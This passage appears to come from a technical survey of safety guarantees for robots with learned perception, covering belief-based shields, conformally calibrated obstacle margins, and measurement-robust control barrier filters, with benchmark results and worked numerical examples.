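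One feature is the product of an uncertain belief and an uncertain observation probability. Scarbro and Mangal replace it with four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick envelope, which every possible product satisfies. In the two-state example, a belief of 0.5 and an observation probability of 0.8 have a product of 0.40, but the inequalities allow anything from 0.39 to 0.41. This slack makes the set slightly too large. The other feature is the division by N, which the Charnes–Cooper transformation removes by rescaling all the variables, without adding any slack.

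Enlarging the set can lower an action's worst-case total but never raise it. The approximation may therefore block a harmless action, but it cannot allow one that the exact set would block.

Scarbro and Mangal measured how much conservatism this adds by comparing the envelope with a large sample of definitely possible beliefs on 200 runs of an aircraft taxiing task. On average, the envelope's worst-case probability that an action was permissible was about 0.05 below the sample's. The largest gap within a run was much wider, with a median of 0.36, and it reached 0.98 or more in a tenth of the runs. In those runs, at some point, an action was almost certainly permissible under every sampled belief but almost certainly forbidden under the envelope's worst case. The sample may have missed some bad beliefs, so these gaps can overstate the added conservatism.

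Another part of the conservatism comes from letting the error rates change within their intervals at every step. If the rates are constant, the envelope includes behavior that cannot occur. When Scarbro and Mangal held the rates fixed during each sampled run, the median of the largest gap rose to 0.46.

### Two separate probabilities

Scarbro and Mangal prove one theorem about single actions and another about whole runs. For single actions, if the true error rates all lie within their intervals, then any action the shield permits has probability at least β, given the history so far, of being one that the perfect-perception shield would permit in the true state.

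The theorem about whole runs needs a set of safe states in which the system starts. It also needs a number γ such that, from any safe state, every action the perfect-perception shield permits keeps the system in the safe set with probability at least γ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the system then stays in the safe set for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)^H

The proof multiplies the chance of a suitable action by the chance that the action works, once for every step. This is valid if the system can't return to the safe set after leaving it and the perfect-perception shield permits no actions outside that set.

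Of the two probabilities in the theorem, δ applies once, when the team collects its labelled images, and (βγ)^H applies separately to each run. Suppose the team sets δ = 0.05 and installs the same intervals in 1,000 robots. If the sample is misleading, the guarantee fails for all 1,000 robots in every run. With β = 0.99, γ = 1 and H = 20 steps, (βγ)^H is about 82%, so the team can expect at least about 820 of 1,000 runs to stay safe if the sample is good.

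This lower limit falls to 36% after 20 steps at β = 0.95, and to 12% at β = 0.9. For a robot that decides ten times a second, a 95% guarantee over one minute requires βγ to be about 0.99991. If observation probabilities are known only to within a few percentage points, few actions would meet this threshold. The theorem also assumes that the shield always has an action to permit, so it gives no protection once the robot is in a stuck state.

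### Ruling states out completely

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes an older method that uses the history of observations without any probabilities. It tracks only the belief support, which is the set of states that remain possible. The paper calls a support winning if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid every unsafe state and reaches the goal with probability one. The shield permits an action only if every support that could result is also winning. The designer has to know which transitions and observations are possible, but not how likely they are.

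The guarantee is stronger than a lower limit such as (βγ)^H because it rules out unsafe states for any number of steps. Carr and colleagues tested it on six grid-based tasks with a standard learning algorithm. Averaged over the tasks, the agent without a shield broke the safety rules in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and the shielded agent in none. In a maze with hidden traps, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without the shield but reached the goal after about 47 with it. They also removed the shield after the first 1,000 episodes. Switching it off abruptly led to 1,867 violations during training, while fading it out led to 27.

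This approach is much harder to use with an image classifier. Networks occasionally confuse states that have little in common, and each possible confusion keeps another state in the support. A state with a probability of 0.0001 then restricts the agent as much as one with a probability of 0.49. If no action is safe in all the remaining states, the shield blocks every action.

### Results on four benchmarks

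Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields on four simulated tasks:

- TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 observations. An aircraft must stay close to the centre line of a taxiway and point along it for 20 steps. The error rates come from a real perception network.
- Obstacle has 50 states but only three observations, and the agent must avoid the obstacles in a grid for 25 steps.
- CartPole has 82 states and 82 observations. A cart has to balance a pole for 15 steps, using a perception model that Scarbro and Mangal trained and deliberately degraded.
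- Refuel has 344 states and 29 observations. A rover must cross a grid in 30 steps without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel.

Obstacle and Refuel are adapted from tasks that Carr and colleagues used. In Refuel, Scarbro and Mangal hid whether the rover had crashed and whether it still had fuel, because a trained agent could solve the original almost perfectly.

Besides the envelope and the support-based shield, the comparison includes three others. One uses only the current observation, another tracks a single belief based on the estimated error rates, and the third tracks up to 500 sampled beliefs. The third needs less computation than the envelope but has no guarantee, because it can miss the worst belief. In every task, a neural network trained to avoid failure proposed the actions, and the shield replaced each blocked action with a random permitted one.

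The table gives each shield's result at the β with the fewest failures, except for the support-based shield, which has no β. The first number is the percentage of 200 runs that ended in failure, and the second is the percentage that ended in a stuck state. The remaining runs finished safely.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
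| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Belief support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |

These figures come from the supplementary tables. The paper's text gives different ones, evidently from an earlier round of experiments. In those, the envelope failed in 40% of runs on TaxiNet and got stuck in 32%, while the single belief failed in 44% and got stuck in 12%. The envelope fails less often in both rounds, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

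On TaxiNet, the shields with the fewest failures are useless in practice because they never let a run finish. The support-based shield found no winning support, so it blocked nearly every run from the start. The envelope let 53% of runs finish safely, but another quarter failed. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this mostly to the perception model, whose output often leaves several positions plausible.

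The drawback of caution is clearer on Obstacle. Compared with the single belief, the envelope cut failures from 16% to 5.5%, but it also cut safe runs from 31.5% to 14%. On CartPole, the current observation almost identifies the state, so all four shields that could run did equally well and the history added little.

The ranking changes if the designer picks β to maximise safe runs. On TaxiNet, the single belief at β = 0.9 finished 63% of runs safely, failed in 36% and got stuck in 1%. Whether that beats the envelope's 53% depends on how serious it is to get stuck. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and wait for help, but a cart with a falling pole cannot. On Refuel, the shield that used only the current observation finished 97% of runs safely at β = 0.5. It probably blocked few actions at such a low threshold and left most choices to the trained network. The tables include no runs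 without a shield, so they do not show how much safety any of the shields added.

Scarbro and Mangal also tested the shields under the worst fixed error rates that an optimiser could find within the intervals. The envelope's failures rose only from 25.5% to 27% on TaxiNet and from 5.5% to 7.5% on Obstacle, but its stuck runs on TaxiNet rose from 21.5% to 34.5%. In further TaxiNet runs, they varied δ between 0.01 and 0.30 and found that it affected the results less than β did. Under the worst-case rates at β = 0.9, the envelope's lowest failure rate in these runs was 27%, against 29.5% for the single belief, which got stuck far less often.

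None of these tests checked the calibration. The simulator drew the perception model's outputs using error rates inside the intervals, so the main premise of both theorems was true by construction. The simulator could not produce a change of lighting or the same glare in ten successive images.

### Where the envelope becomes too slow

Scarbro and Mangal measured the time each shield needed for one decision on a 48-core server processor:

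| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 1.6 µs | microseconds | 2.0 µs | 0.1 ms |
| Single belief | 9.4 µs | 31.6 µs | 32.0 µs | 0.2 ms |
| Envelope | 83.1 ms | 643.1 ms | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 21.2 ms | 67.0 ms | 7.1 ms | 383.9 ms |
| Belief support | 0.9 µs | microseconds | 3.2 µs | too large |

A robot that decides ten times a second has 100 ms per decision. The envelope just meets that limit with 16 states but takes more than six times the limit with 50. At every step it needs two linear programs per state, and each program also grows with the number of states. TaxiNet needs 32 programs with up to about 80 variables each, and Refuel would need 688 with up to about 1,700. The sound version therefore stopped being practical somewhere between the 50 states of Obstacle and the 82 of CartPole. Even 82 states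 describe a camera-based robot's world only coarsely, since ten bins for each of two coordinates already make 100 states.

The support-based shield is fast in use because it does its heavy computation in advance. But on Refuel, hiding the crash and fuel signals left so many possible supports that this computation could not finish. Scarbro and Mangal recommend the envelope for small models or infrequent decisions, and the single belief as the lightweight default, although the single belief has no guarantee against errors in the estimated rates.

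## Error bounds calibrated over whole environments

Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee weakens with every step, because the network may err on each new image. Mei, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, avoid this by calibrating a perception model over whole rooms instead of single images. In a chosen share of new rooms, the model's errors stay within a margin at every position where the robot might stand, so the margin holds whatever route the robot takes. They believe this was the first method to make the calibration of a black-box perception system robust to changes in the robot's route. Their robot follows a conventional path planner, not a learned policy, but the perception part of the proof applies to both.

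### One score per room

The method, PWC for short, starts from a pre-trained network called 3DETR, which takes the output of a depth camera and draws a box around each object it finds. These boxes are often too small or slightly out of place, so PWC enlarges all of them by the same distance ε on every side. Calibration determines ε:

1. Collect rooms in which the true position of every obstacle is known. Mei and colleagues generated 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m, with one to five chairs.
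2. Choose a fixed set of positions and run the detector from each of them in every room, keeping the 15 most likely boxes each time.
3. For each room, find the smallest enlargement at which the boxes cover every visible part of every chair from every position. This is the room's score.
4. Sort the 400 scores and take one near the top of the list as ε.

The allowed miss rate α was 0.15, for which the standard conformal formula gives the 341st smallest score. Mei and colleagues also wanted at most a 1% chance (δ = 0.01) that an unrepresentative sample of calibration rooms would leave the true miss rate above α. By a binomial calculation, this requires roughly the 357th smallest score.

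Unlike the margin in VSRL, the score also accounts for chairs that the detector misses. A missed chair gives the room a high score because the other boxes have to grow until they reach it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose a team sets α = 0.2 and has nine calibration rooms with 100 positions each. In every room, 95 positions need an enlargement of at most 0.05 m, and the other five need more. The largest enlargements needed in the nine rooms are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 m.

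Image-by-image calibration pools all 900 errors and takes the 721st smallest, which is at most 0.05 m. Room-by-room calibration takes the eighth smallest of the nine rooms' worst errors, which is 0.70 m. The smaller margin is enough for 95% of the images but fails somewhere in every room. The error exceeds this margin only at the five difficult positions, so a robot whose route keeps leading through them would exceed it repeatedly.

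The real margins differed by about as much. PWC needed 0.75 m, while a version that averaged errors over rooms and positions needed 0.05 m. With 0.75 m added on each side, a chair 0.5 m wide takes up 2 m of an 8 m room.

### Why the margin holds on any route

Suppose a robot enters a new room drawn from the same source as the calibration rooms. Unless the calibration rooms were unrepresentative, the new room's score is at most ε with probability at least 85%. If it is, then by definition the enlarged boxes cover all visible chairs from every sampled position. The robot's route is a sequence of these positions, so the boxes are large enough at every step, whichever route the policy chooses.

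A difference between the calibration data and the data met in use is called distribution shift. PWC avoids the shift that the policy causes, including the shift that occurs when a new margin changes the robot's route. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the same problem for robots that update their safety margins while coordinating.

The probability also does not fall as the journey gets longer, because a margin that is large enough for a room is large enough at every step. In rooms where the margin is too small, up to 15% of the total, part of a chair may look like free space from at least one position, and a robot that works there all day may pass through that position repeatedly. Because coverage is an average over rooms, the 15% could include, for example, every room with a glass table.

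The argument assumes that new rooms resemble the old ones, so, like the other conformal methods, it does not protect against deployment shift. It also assumes that obstacles stay still and that the robot knows its own position. Sensor errors may differ between positions, but the error at each position must be the same every time. Mei and colleagues suggest adding time to the state to handle errors that vary over time, but they did not try this.

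The proof covers only the sampled positions. PWC uses the same sample for calibration and as the points through which it routes the robot, but a moving robot also takes images between those points. The paper gives the sample size as 400 in its main text and 2,000 in its appendix. The margin was 0.71 m with 1,050 positions, 0.69 m with 1,500 and 0.75 m with 2,000. Since the margin hardly depended on sampling density, the gaps may matter little in rooms like these, but the experiments did not test this directly.

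### How the planner uses the enlarged boxes

If the robot treated every enlarged box as solid for the whole journey, it would often find no way through. PWC therefore treats a place as occupied only if every view of it so far has put it inside an enlarged box. Suppose that, along one line across the room, the box seen from the door covers 2.0 to 4.0 m and the box seen from the window covers 3.0 to 5.0 m. If both boxes contain the chair, it must be between 3.0 and 4.0 m, and the rest is free.

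This step relies on the room-level guarantee, under which either the boxes from every view contain the chair or nothing is guaranteed about the room. If the margin were calibrated image by image, a single bad image could erase part of a real chair from the map, and later images could not restore it.

The planner keeps the robot inside the space known to be free and treats unseen space as off limits. It also rejects any state from which a collision would be unavoidable, which extends the wall robot's braking rule to two dimensions. If the goal is out of sight, the robot heads for a point on the edge of the known free space, looks again and replans. Mei and colleagues prove that any planner that follows these rules collides in at most a fraction α of new rooms, again with 99% confidence in the calibration data.

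### Simulated rooms

In 100 new simulated rooms with α = 0.15, the robot had no collisions. It reached its goal in 90 rooms, and in seven the map at some point showed part of a chair as free space. Mei and colleagues compared this with a rule that enlarges each box more when the network's confidence score is lower. With that rule, the robot reached its goal in 97 rooms, seven more than with the certified margin, but its map was wrong in 67 and it collided in three.

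The version with the averaged margin exceeded the permitted rate of map errors at every value of α tested. Yet in those runs the robot collided in only 1% to 5% of rooms, below the 15% limit, because the rooms were fairly open and it could misjudge a chair without hitting it. In a harder test, with a single chair directly between the robot and its goal, the averaged margin and the unmodified detector both exceeded the collision limit, but PWC did not.

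In another test, Mei and colleagues changed how strongly the planner favours getting closer to the goal. With the averaged margin, collisions fell from 14% to 2% while map errors rose from 54% to 64%. PWC had no collisions and at most 2% map errors under either setting. This supports the claim that PWC's margin does not depend on the route. However, the drop in collisions with the averaged margin shows that changing the planner can also make a badly calibrated robot safer.

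The margin hindered the robot much more when the chairs stood at an angle. The boxes are aligned with the walls, so they fit a rotated chair badly, and ε grew to 1.10 m. Mei and colleagues then replaced the detector with NU-MCC, a network that predicts how far each point in the room is from the nearest surface. A point counts as occupied if its predicted distance is below a threshold, which they calibrated in the same way, using 300 rooms and 812 positions. The robot still had no collisions, and its success rate rose by 46% according to the abstract, or 40% according to the main text.

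Better training also reduces the margin, but it leaves fewer rooms for calibration. With 200 of the 400 rooms used to fine-tune the detector and 200 to calibrate it, ε fell to 0.64 m and the robot reached the goal in 94% of rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, ε rose to 0.93 m and success fell to 76%, because with so few calibration rooms, 99% confidence requires setting ε from a score very close to the worst one.

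### Real rooms

For the hardware tests, Mei and colleagues used a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in a real room of the same size, with chairs that the detector had not seen in training or calibration. They kept α = 0.15 and used the 0.73 m margin from simulation. This margin leaves the robot less than 0.4 m in a 1.8 m gap between two chairs, at least until further views shrink the boxes.

In 30 arrangements, with the robot moving at about 0.4 m/s on average, PWC collided in three, or 10%. The averaged margin, here only 0.02 m, led to map errors in every run and collisions in half. The abstract gives a 93.3% reduction in map errors, which implies that PWC had them in only two runs. At least one of its three collisions therefore seems to have happened with a correct map, perhaps because of an error in the robot's motion model or position estimate.

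In a second series, the robot moved at 1.5 m/s through 15 new arrangements. With PWC, it collided in three (20%) and reached the goal in eight. With the averaged margin, it collided in ten and reached the goal in five. PWC's collision rate was above the 15% limit, but the sample is too small to show that the guarantee failed. If the true rate were exactly 15%, three or more collisions in 15 runs would still occur about 40% of the time.

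These results are also a weaker test of the theorem than they appear. The calibration rooms had one to five chairs, while the real arrangements had four to eight in the first series and six in the second. The theorem does not formally apply to these more cluttered rooms. PWC still did much better than the averaged margin, which is encouraging evidence of its robustness.

### Replacing the planner with a learned policy

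Mei and colleagues did not test a learned policy. If one replaced the planner, the perception guarantee would still hold, because it covers every sampled position at once. The agent could train in the calibration rooms without invalidating ε. But if training also changed the perception model, the team would need to recalibrate it.

The guarantee against collisions depends on the planner never leaving known free space or entering a state from which it can't stop. A trained network might do either, so a shield would have to check each proposed action against the enlarged boxes and permit it only if the robot could still stop within the free space afterwards. During training, the agent might then learn to choose viewpoints that shrink the boxes quickly.

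A learned policy could also reach views that the sample leaves out. The planner's states consist of position and velocity, with no separate entry for camera direction. A policy free to turn the camera would need a calibration that covers the directions it could turn to, and probably a larger margin. A policy that learned to push chairs aside would violate the assumption that obstacles stay still.

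### Labels, changing scenes and motion errors

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) later extended the approach to hazards that need different clearances, for example 1 m from trees and 3 m from cars. The robot builds a map in which each cell has a probability for every label. An environment's score is the largest labelling error in any cell, at any time and on any path. The calibrated threshold gives each cell a set of possible labels, and the planner uses the one that requires the most distance. If no path remains, the robot explores until the map improves. Sundarsingh and colleagues use a finite selection of the infinitely many paths, which leaves the same kind of gap as the sampled positions in PWC. Their guarantee also excludes objects from which the sensor receives no measurement.

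Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, argue that a threshold fixed in advance can't adapt when a robot enters a different kind of room or encounters a kind of object not on its list. Their system recalibrates as it runs, using a larger model that identifies the objects after a short delay. It widens its sets of possible labels after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. In 2,195 simulated episodes, the share that ended because the robot came too close to an object fell from 25.5% with a purely geometric map to 9.8%, and the share in which it reached all its targets rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. In 30 trials with a real four-legged robot, the sets contained the true label 90.73% of the time, against a target of 90%.

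This guarantee applies to the long-run average and gives no probability for any particular room. The system corrects itself only after making mistakes, so it may make several in quick succession when the scene changes. It also adds no extra clearance around a new kind of object until the larger model has named it. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to prepare for such changes. They use a diffusion model and widen the conformal bounds to allow for differences between the generated data and the real data. They tested this in simulation.

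PWC applies the same margin to every view, whether easy or difficult. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) varies the margin with the camera image, but for a different error. Its margin covers the gap between where a motion model predicts the robot will go and where it actually goes. The method groups calibration data from other, visually similar environments by camera view, speed and action, and calibrates each group separately. A robot calibrated on a few icy roads could then leave more room on the next one. The method assumes that the robot knows its position and detects obstacles adequately, so it would complement PWC, which leaves errors in the motion model to the planner.

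## Perception error as a safety margin in continuous control

PWC uses its margin to enlarge the obstacles on a map. When a command, such as a speed or a torque, can take any value in a range, the margin can also limit the command, so that a robot drives more slowly when its distance from a wall is uncertain. The usual tool for this is a barrier function, which comes with a rule for how quickly a system may approach danger.

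### The barrier condition and the smallest safe change

A barrier function h gives each state a number that is non-negative wherever the system is safe. The controller may only choose commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is the gain. As h shrinks, so does the rate at which it may fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A system that starts safe therefore stays safe.

For the wall robot, let h be the distance d, and suppose the robot can now set its speed v directly. The distance falls at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ κd. With κ = 1 per second, the speed limit is 2 m/s at a distance of 2 m and 1 m/s at 1 m. A robot that starts at 2 m and always drives at the limit is 0.74 m from the wall after one second and 0.27 m after two, and never touches the wall. If it updates its speed only ten times a second, it is still safe for any κ up to 10 per second, because it covers at most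 a fraction κ/10 of the remaining distance between updates. A heavier robot, which cannot change speed instantly, needs a barrier function that also accounts for its speed.

A safety filter can use this condition as its constraint when it searches for the safe command closest to the policy's proposal. At a distance of 2 m, the filter leaves a proposed speed of 1 m/s unchanged and lowers a proposed 2.5 m/s to 2 m/s. If the policy controls steering as well as speed, the closest safe command may be a slight turn.

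The condition does not depend on what proposed the command, so the same filter can be used with a hand-written controller or a learned policy. However, the safety theorem requires the final command to vary smoothly enough with the state, which rules out a policy that explores by picking random actions. The filters described below were all tested with conventional controllers, so the results show how well they handle perception error but not how they affect learning.

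### Tightening the condition by ε

The filter needs h and its rate of change at the true state, but a camera gives it only an estimate of that state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) shows how much stricter the barrier condition must be at the estimate to guarantee that it holds at the true state.

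Write the condition as c ≥ 0, where c is the sum of three parts:

- the rate at which h would change if the controller did nothing;
- the effect of the command u on that rate;
- κh.

Each part changes by a limited amount from one state to a nearby one. The limit per unit of distance is its Lipschitz constant, and L₁, L₂ and L₃ stand for the constants of the three parts in that order. If the true state is within ε of the estimate, then c at the true state is lower than c at the estimate by at most

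ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖ + L₃)

where ‖u‖ is the size of the command. The filter therefore requires c at the estimate to be at least this large, and c at the true state cannot then be negative.

In the wall example, nothing moves without a command, and a given speed reduces the distance at the same rate everywhere, so L₁ and L₂ are zero. The third part is κd, which changes by κ per metre. With d now standing for the measured distance, the tightened condition is

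v ≤ κ(d − ε)

With κ = 1 per second, d = 2 m and ε = 0.5 m, the speed limit falls from 2.0 to 1.5 m/s. Driving at the limit, the robot takes 1.10 s instead of 0.69 s to go from a measured distance of 2 m to 1 m. It comes to rest at a measured distance of 0.5 m, where its true distance from the wall may be anywhere between 0 and 1 m.

The term L₂‖u‖ matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. For example, steering past an obstacle changes its bearing faster when the obstacle is close. If the distance is uncertain, so is the effect of a sharp turn, and the filter requires a larger safety margin for large commands than for small ones. If ε is large enough, the uncertainty outweighs the benefit of any command, and the condition can hold only if the system would be safe without intervention.

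Designers often let the filter violate the constraint, with a large penalty in the optimisation, so that it can always return a command. Dean and colleagues point out that this relaxed filter does not necessarily enforce safety.

The theorem also requires that each image correspond to exactly one state and that the perception error be the same each time the robot returns to a state. A blank wall that looks the same from 0.3 m as from 1 m violates the first condition.

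Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The filter's barrier functions limit how fast the Segway may tip based on how much further it can safely lean. With a constant error of 0.2 in the pitch angle, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set and the tightened one did not. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated position and pitch from a virtual camera. In that run, the largest error under the tightened filter was 0.201, just above the 0.2 it assumed, so the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply, though the Segway stayed safe. The Lipschitz constants were estimated from the steepest slopes on a grid of states, so a steeper slope between grid points would make the margin too small.

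### Where ε came from

VSRL required the designer to choose ε. A year before the Segway tests, *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to learn ε for systems with known linear dynamics. It treats the camera and the perception model together as a virtual sensor and bounds that sensor's error near the training data.

The bound starts from the error on a training image and adds a slope S times the distance from the state where the camera took that image. Suppose the error at 2.0 m from the wall is 0.05 m, and it changes by at most 0.3 m per metre nearby. At 2.5 m, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20 m. To estimate S, the designer takes many more images around each training point and uses the steepest change in error. The true slope could be steeper between these samples, so the method adds a correction, which depends on a further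 assumption about smoothness. The number of samples grows quickly with the number of state variables. With ten positions per variable, each training point needs 100 samples for two variables and 10,000 for four.

The bound holds only near the training data, but perception errors can push the robot away from it, where the errors can grow. Dean and colleagues solve this by designing the controller so that each round of this feedback is smaller than the last. With S = 0.3, an extra 0.10 m of deviation adds at most 0.03 m of perception error. If the controller keeps the further deviation caused by that 0.03 m below 0.10 m, the robot stays near the training data.

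In the Segway paper's model of perception error, one term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nearby training images, so halving it takes four times as many images. The paper therefore advises collecting the most images in the states where the filter can tolerate the least error.

Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) took the bound from conformal calibration instead. Suganda and Hu (2026) explain in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* that this gives a probability of safety under random sensor noise without assuming a particular noise distribution. Calibration can still require smoothness, however. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a method that covers the state space with a grid of sample states and assumes that the sensor and the estimate change continuously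 between them.

None of these bounds adapts if fog or an unfamiliar obstacle makes the network's errors larger than they were in the designer's data.

### Widening the margin for unfamiliar images

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) increases ε when an image looks unlike the training data. Its filter uses the tightened condition from the Segway work, but recalculates the margin for every image from a score of the perception model's uncertainty.

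They tried computing this score with a deep ensemble and with SCOD. The ensemble has five networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and the score is the variance of the networks' estimates. SCOD needs only one trained network. It stores a compressed summary of how the training data constrain the network's weights, and gives a high score to an image that doesn't fit this pattern.

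The score has no physical unit, so calibration has to convert it into an error:

1. Compute the score for each image in a labelled calibration set, and discard every image whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean.
2. For each part of the state, such as distance and heading, divide the error on each remaining image by the score, and keep the largest ratio.
3. For a new image, multiply its score by these ratios and combine the results into a single margin, as the square root of the sum of their squares.

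In an experiment with a small racing car, the average SCOD score in calibration was 4.28, and the largest ratios were 0.0369 for distance and 0.0178 for heading. Multiplying the average score by these ratios gives margins of about 0.16 m and 0.08 radians for a typical measurement in familiar surroundings, which combine to 0.18. In unfamiliar surroundings, the average score was about 2.5 times as high, which raises the combined margin to about 0.44.

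Yun and Azizan claim only empirical safety and do not prove that this margin is large enough for unfamiliar images. They divide the error by an uncertainty score, a method they took from conformal prediction. Because the conformal guarantee does not extend to unfamiliar images, they saw no point in choosing a miss rate and used the largest ratio of error to score instead. The filter is safe if the true error stays within the margin, but the uncertainty is not certified, because nothing guarantees that the error at most doubles when the score doubles.

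The margin did not cover even all the familiar data. Keeping the discarded calibration data would have raised the largest distance ratio from 0.0369 to 0.0857, so the distance error on at least one familiar measurement was more than twice the distance margin.

### Collisions fell to zero, sometimes because the car stopped

The simulated one-tenth-scale racing car used a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, instead of a camera. Its network was trained on circular obstacles with a radius of 0.1 to 0.5 m. The test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2.0 m. A simple controller steered the car straight at a goal behind the obstacle. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

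| Filter | Obstacles | Reached goal | Deadlocked | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | Familiar | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| No margin | Unfamiliar | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | Unfamiliar | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble | Unfamiliar | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

There were no collisions in 1,000 runs, so the collision rate in this test is probably below 0.3%. When the filter used SCOD, far more runs also reached the goal than without a margin.

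The ensemble was slightly better at telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones, but its scores were a poor guide to how large the margin should be, and it made the car deadlock in two thirds of runs. Its scores for unfamiliar scans were often ten or more times as high as for familiar ones, which turns an average margin of 0.20 into 2.0 or more. The barrier function is the angle between the car's heading and the edge of the obstacle. With the settings used, even standing still satisfies the tightened condition only if this angle is at least ε radians. A margin of 0.44 requires about 25 degrees, but a margin of 2.0 requires about 115 degrees, so the car would have to face away from its goal.

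A few calibration points also had a large effect. When Yun and Azizan widened the band of accepted scores from one standard deviation to four, the share of SCOD runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 90.3%. At five, it fell to 28.3% because the band then included the outliers with very low scores and sizeable errors.

The absence of collisions does not show that the margin contained the error. With SCOD, the interval for distance contained the true value in only 21% of time steps and the interval for heading in 54%. The ensemble's wider intervals contained the true values in 70% and nearly 100%. The SCOD car avoided collisions even though its error was probably, most of the time, larger than the theorem allows. Some of these errors may have been in the safe direction or happened when the car had room to spare. The experiments also used the relaxed filter, so the theorem would not have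 applied even with a sufficient margin.

In the second experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had learned to locate a sphere from camera images of high-contrast scenes. The test replaced the sphere with a cube in a washed-out scene that imitated dense fog. By design, the controller steered the robot toward the obstacle. Without a margin, the robot collided in 2% of runs in familiar scenes and 97% in the fog. With either version of ATOM-CBF, it had no collisions in 100 foggy runs. But the test had no goal to reach, so a robot that stayed still would have scored just as well.

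Both experiments had a single stationary obstacle of known size. Yun and Azizan compared their filter only with one that had no margin, so the results don't show whether an adaptive margin works better than a large fixed one.

### Different margins for different states

Suganda and Hu make the comparison with fixed margins, but only in familiar surroundings. In their simulation, a robot follows a leader around an oval track and must keep the leader in view, between 0.3 and 3 m away and within about 44 degrees of the camera's axis. Perception errors are larger near the edge of the image, where an error is also most likely to make the follower lose the leader.

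They divide the states into three regions according to how close the follower is to violating a constraint, and calibrate each region separately with its own miss rate α. α is 0.01 near the limits, 0.10 in the middle region, and 0.45 in the safest. Calibration uses 450 runs. The score is the largest error during a run's time in the region, which is a worst case, as in PWC. The margin changes gradually between regions because a jump in the margin would make the filter's commands jump too.

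This filter, which varies its margin by region, succeeded in 95 of 100 test runs. A filter with no margin succeeded in 4. Using the safest region's margin everywhere gave 23 successes, because that margin was too small near the limits. Using the most cautious margin everywhere gave 73, because it often left the filter with no valid command.

The proved guarantee is much weaker than these results. It adds up the miss rates of the regions a run visits, so a run through all three is safe with probability at least 1 − (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.45) = 44%. Most of this loss comes from the safest region. The proof counts every miss as a possible failure, although a follower with the leader in the middle of its view usually stays safe after one.

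The guarantee also depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that calibration and test runs come from the same controller, but the controller uses the margins that calibration produces. PWC avoids this circularity by checking a fixed set of positions. The second is that the estimated state moves as the equations of motion predict, but the network sorts the leader's bearing into 21 classes, so the estimate jumps by about 4 degrees whenever the class changes. VSRL's proof makes the same assumption about motion. The theorem behind the Segway filter doesn't need it, because the theorem limits how fast the true state approaches danger.

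### Choosing a route on which the camera is accurate

Barrier filters treat the uncertainty at the robot's current position as fixed and correct one command at a time. VISION-SLS, by Leeman and colleagues, plans ahead so that the robot can avoid places where its perception is poor.

A pre-trained vision network turns each image into a long list of features, and a second network compresses these into a few numbers that should depend linearly on the state. Leeman and colleagues measure how far these numbers are from their expected values on labelled images, then fit a smooth curve above most of the errors, which gives a value of ε for every state. An optimiser then jointly chooses the intended route and the feedback rules that correct deviations from it. At each step, it adds up the worst effects of all earlier errors in motion and perception to form a tube around the route that contains every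 state the robot could be in. The whole tube has to satisfy the constraints, so the robot satisfies them at every step of the plan if the error bounds hold.

The optimiser also favours a narrow tube, which steers the plan towards accurate views. In a simulated car park with an overhead camera, a dark patch hid the middle of the scene, and VISION-SLS steered the car around it. Over 750 runs, the car reached its goal without a collision in 98.5% and violated a constraint in 1.6%. A planner that chose its route as if perception were perfect drove through the patch and succeeded in 93.5%. A planner that favoured good views but left no safety margin succeeded in 48.1%. A barrier-function method that used a network's estimate of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with no error bound, succeeded in 65.5%.

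Choosing the route no longer helps when ε is the same everywhere. For a simulated humanoid robot whose joint and position sensors had a uniform error bound, VISION-SLS found the same solution as the planner that assumed perfect perception.

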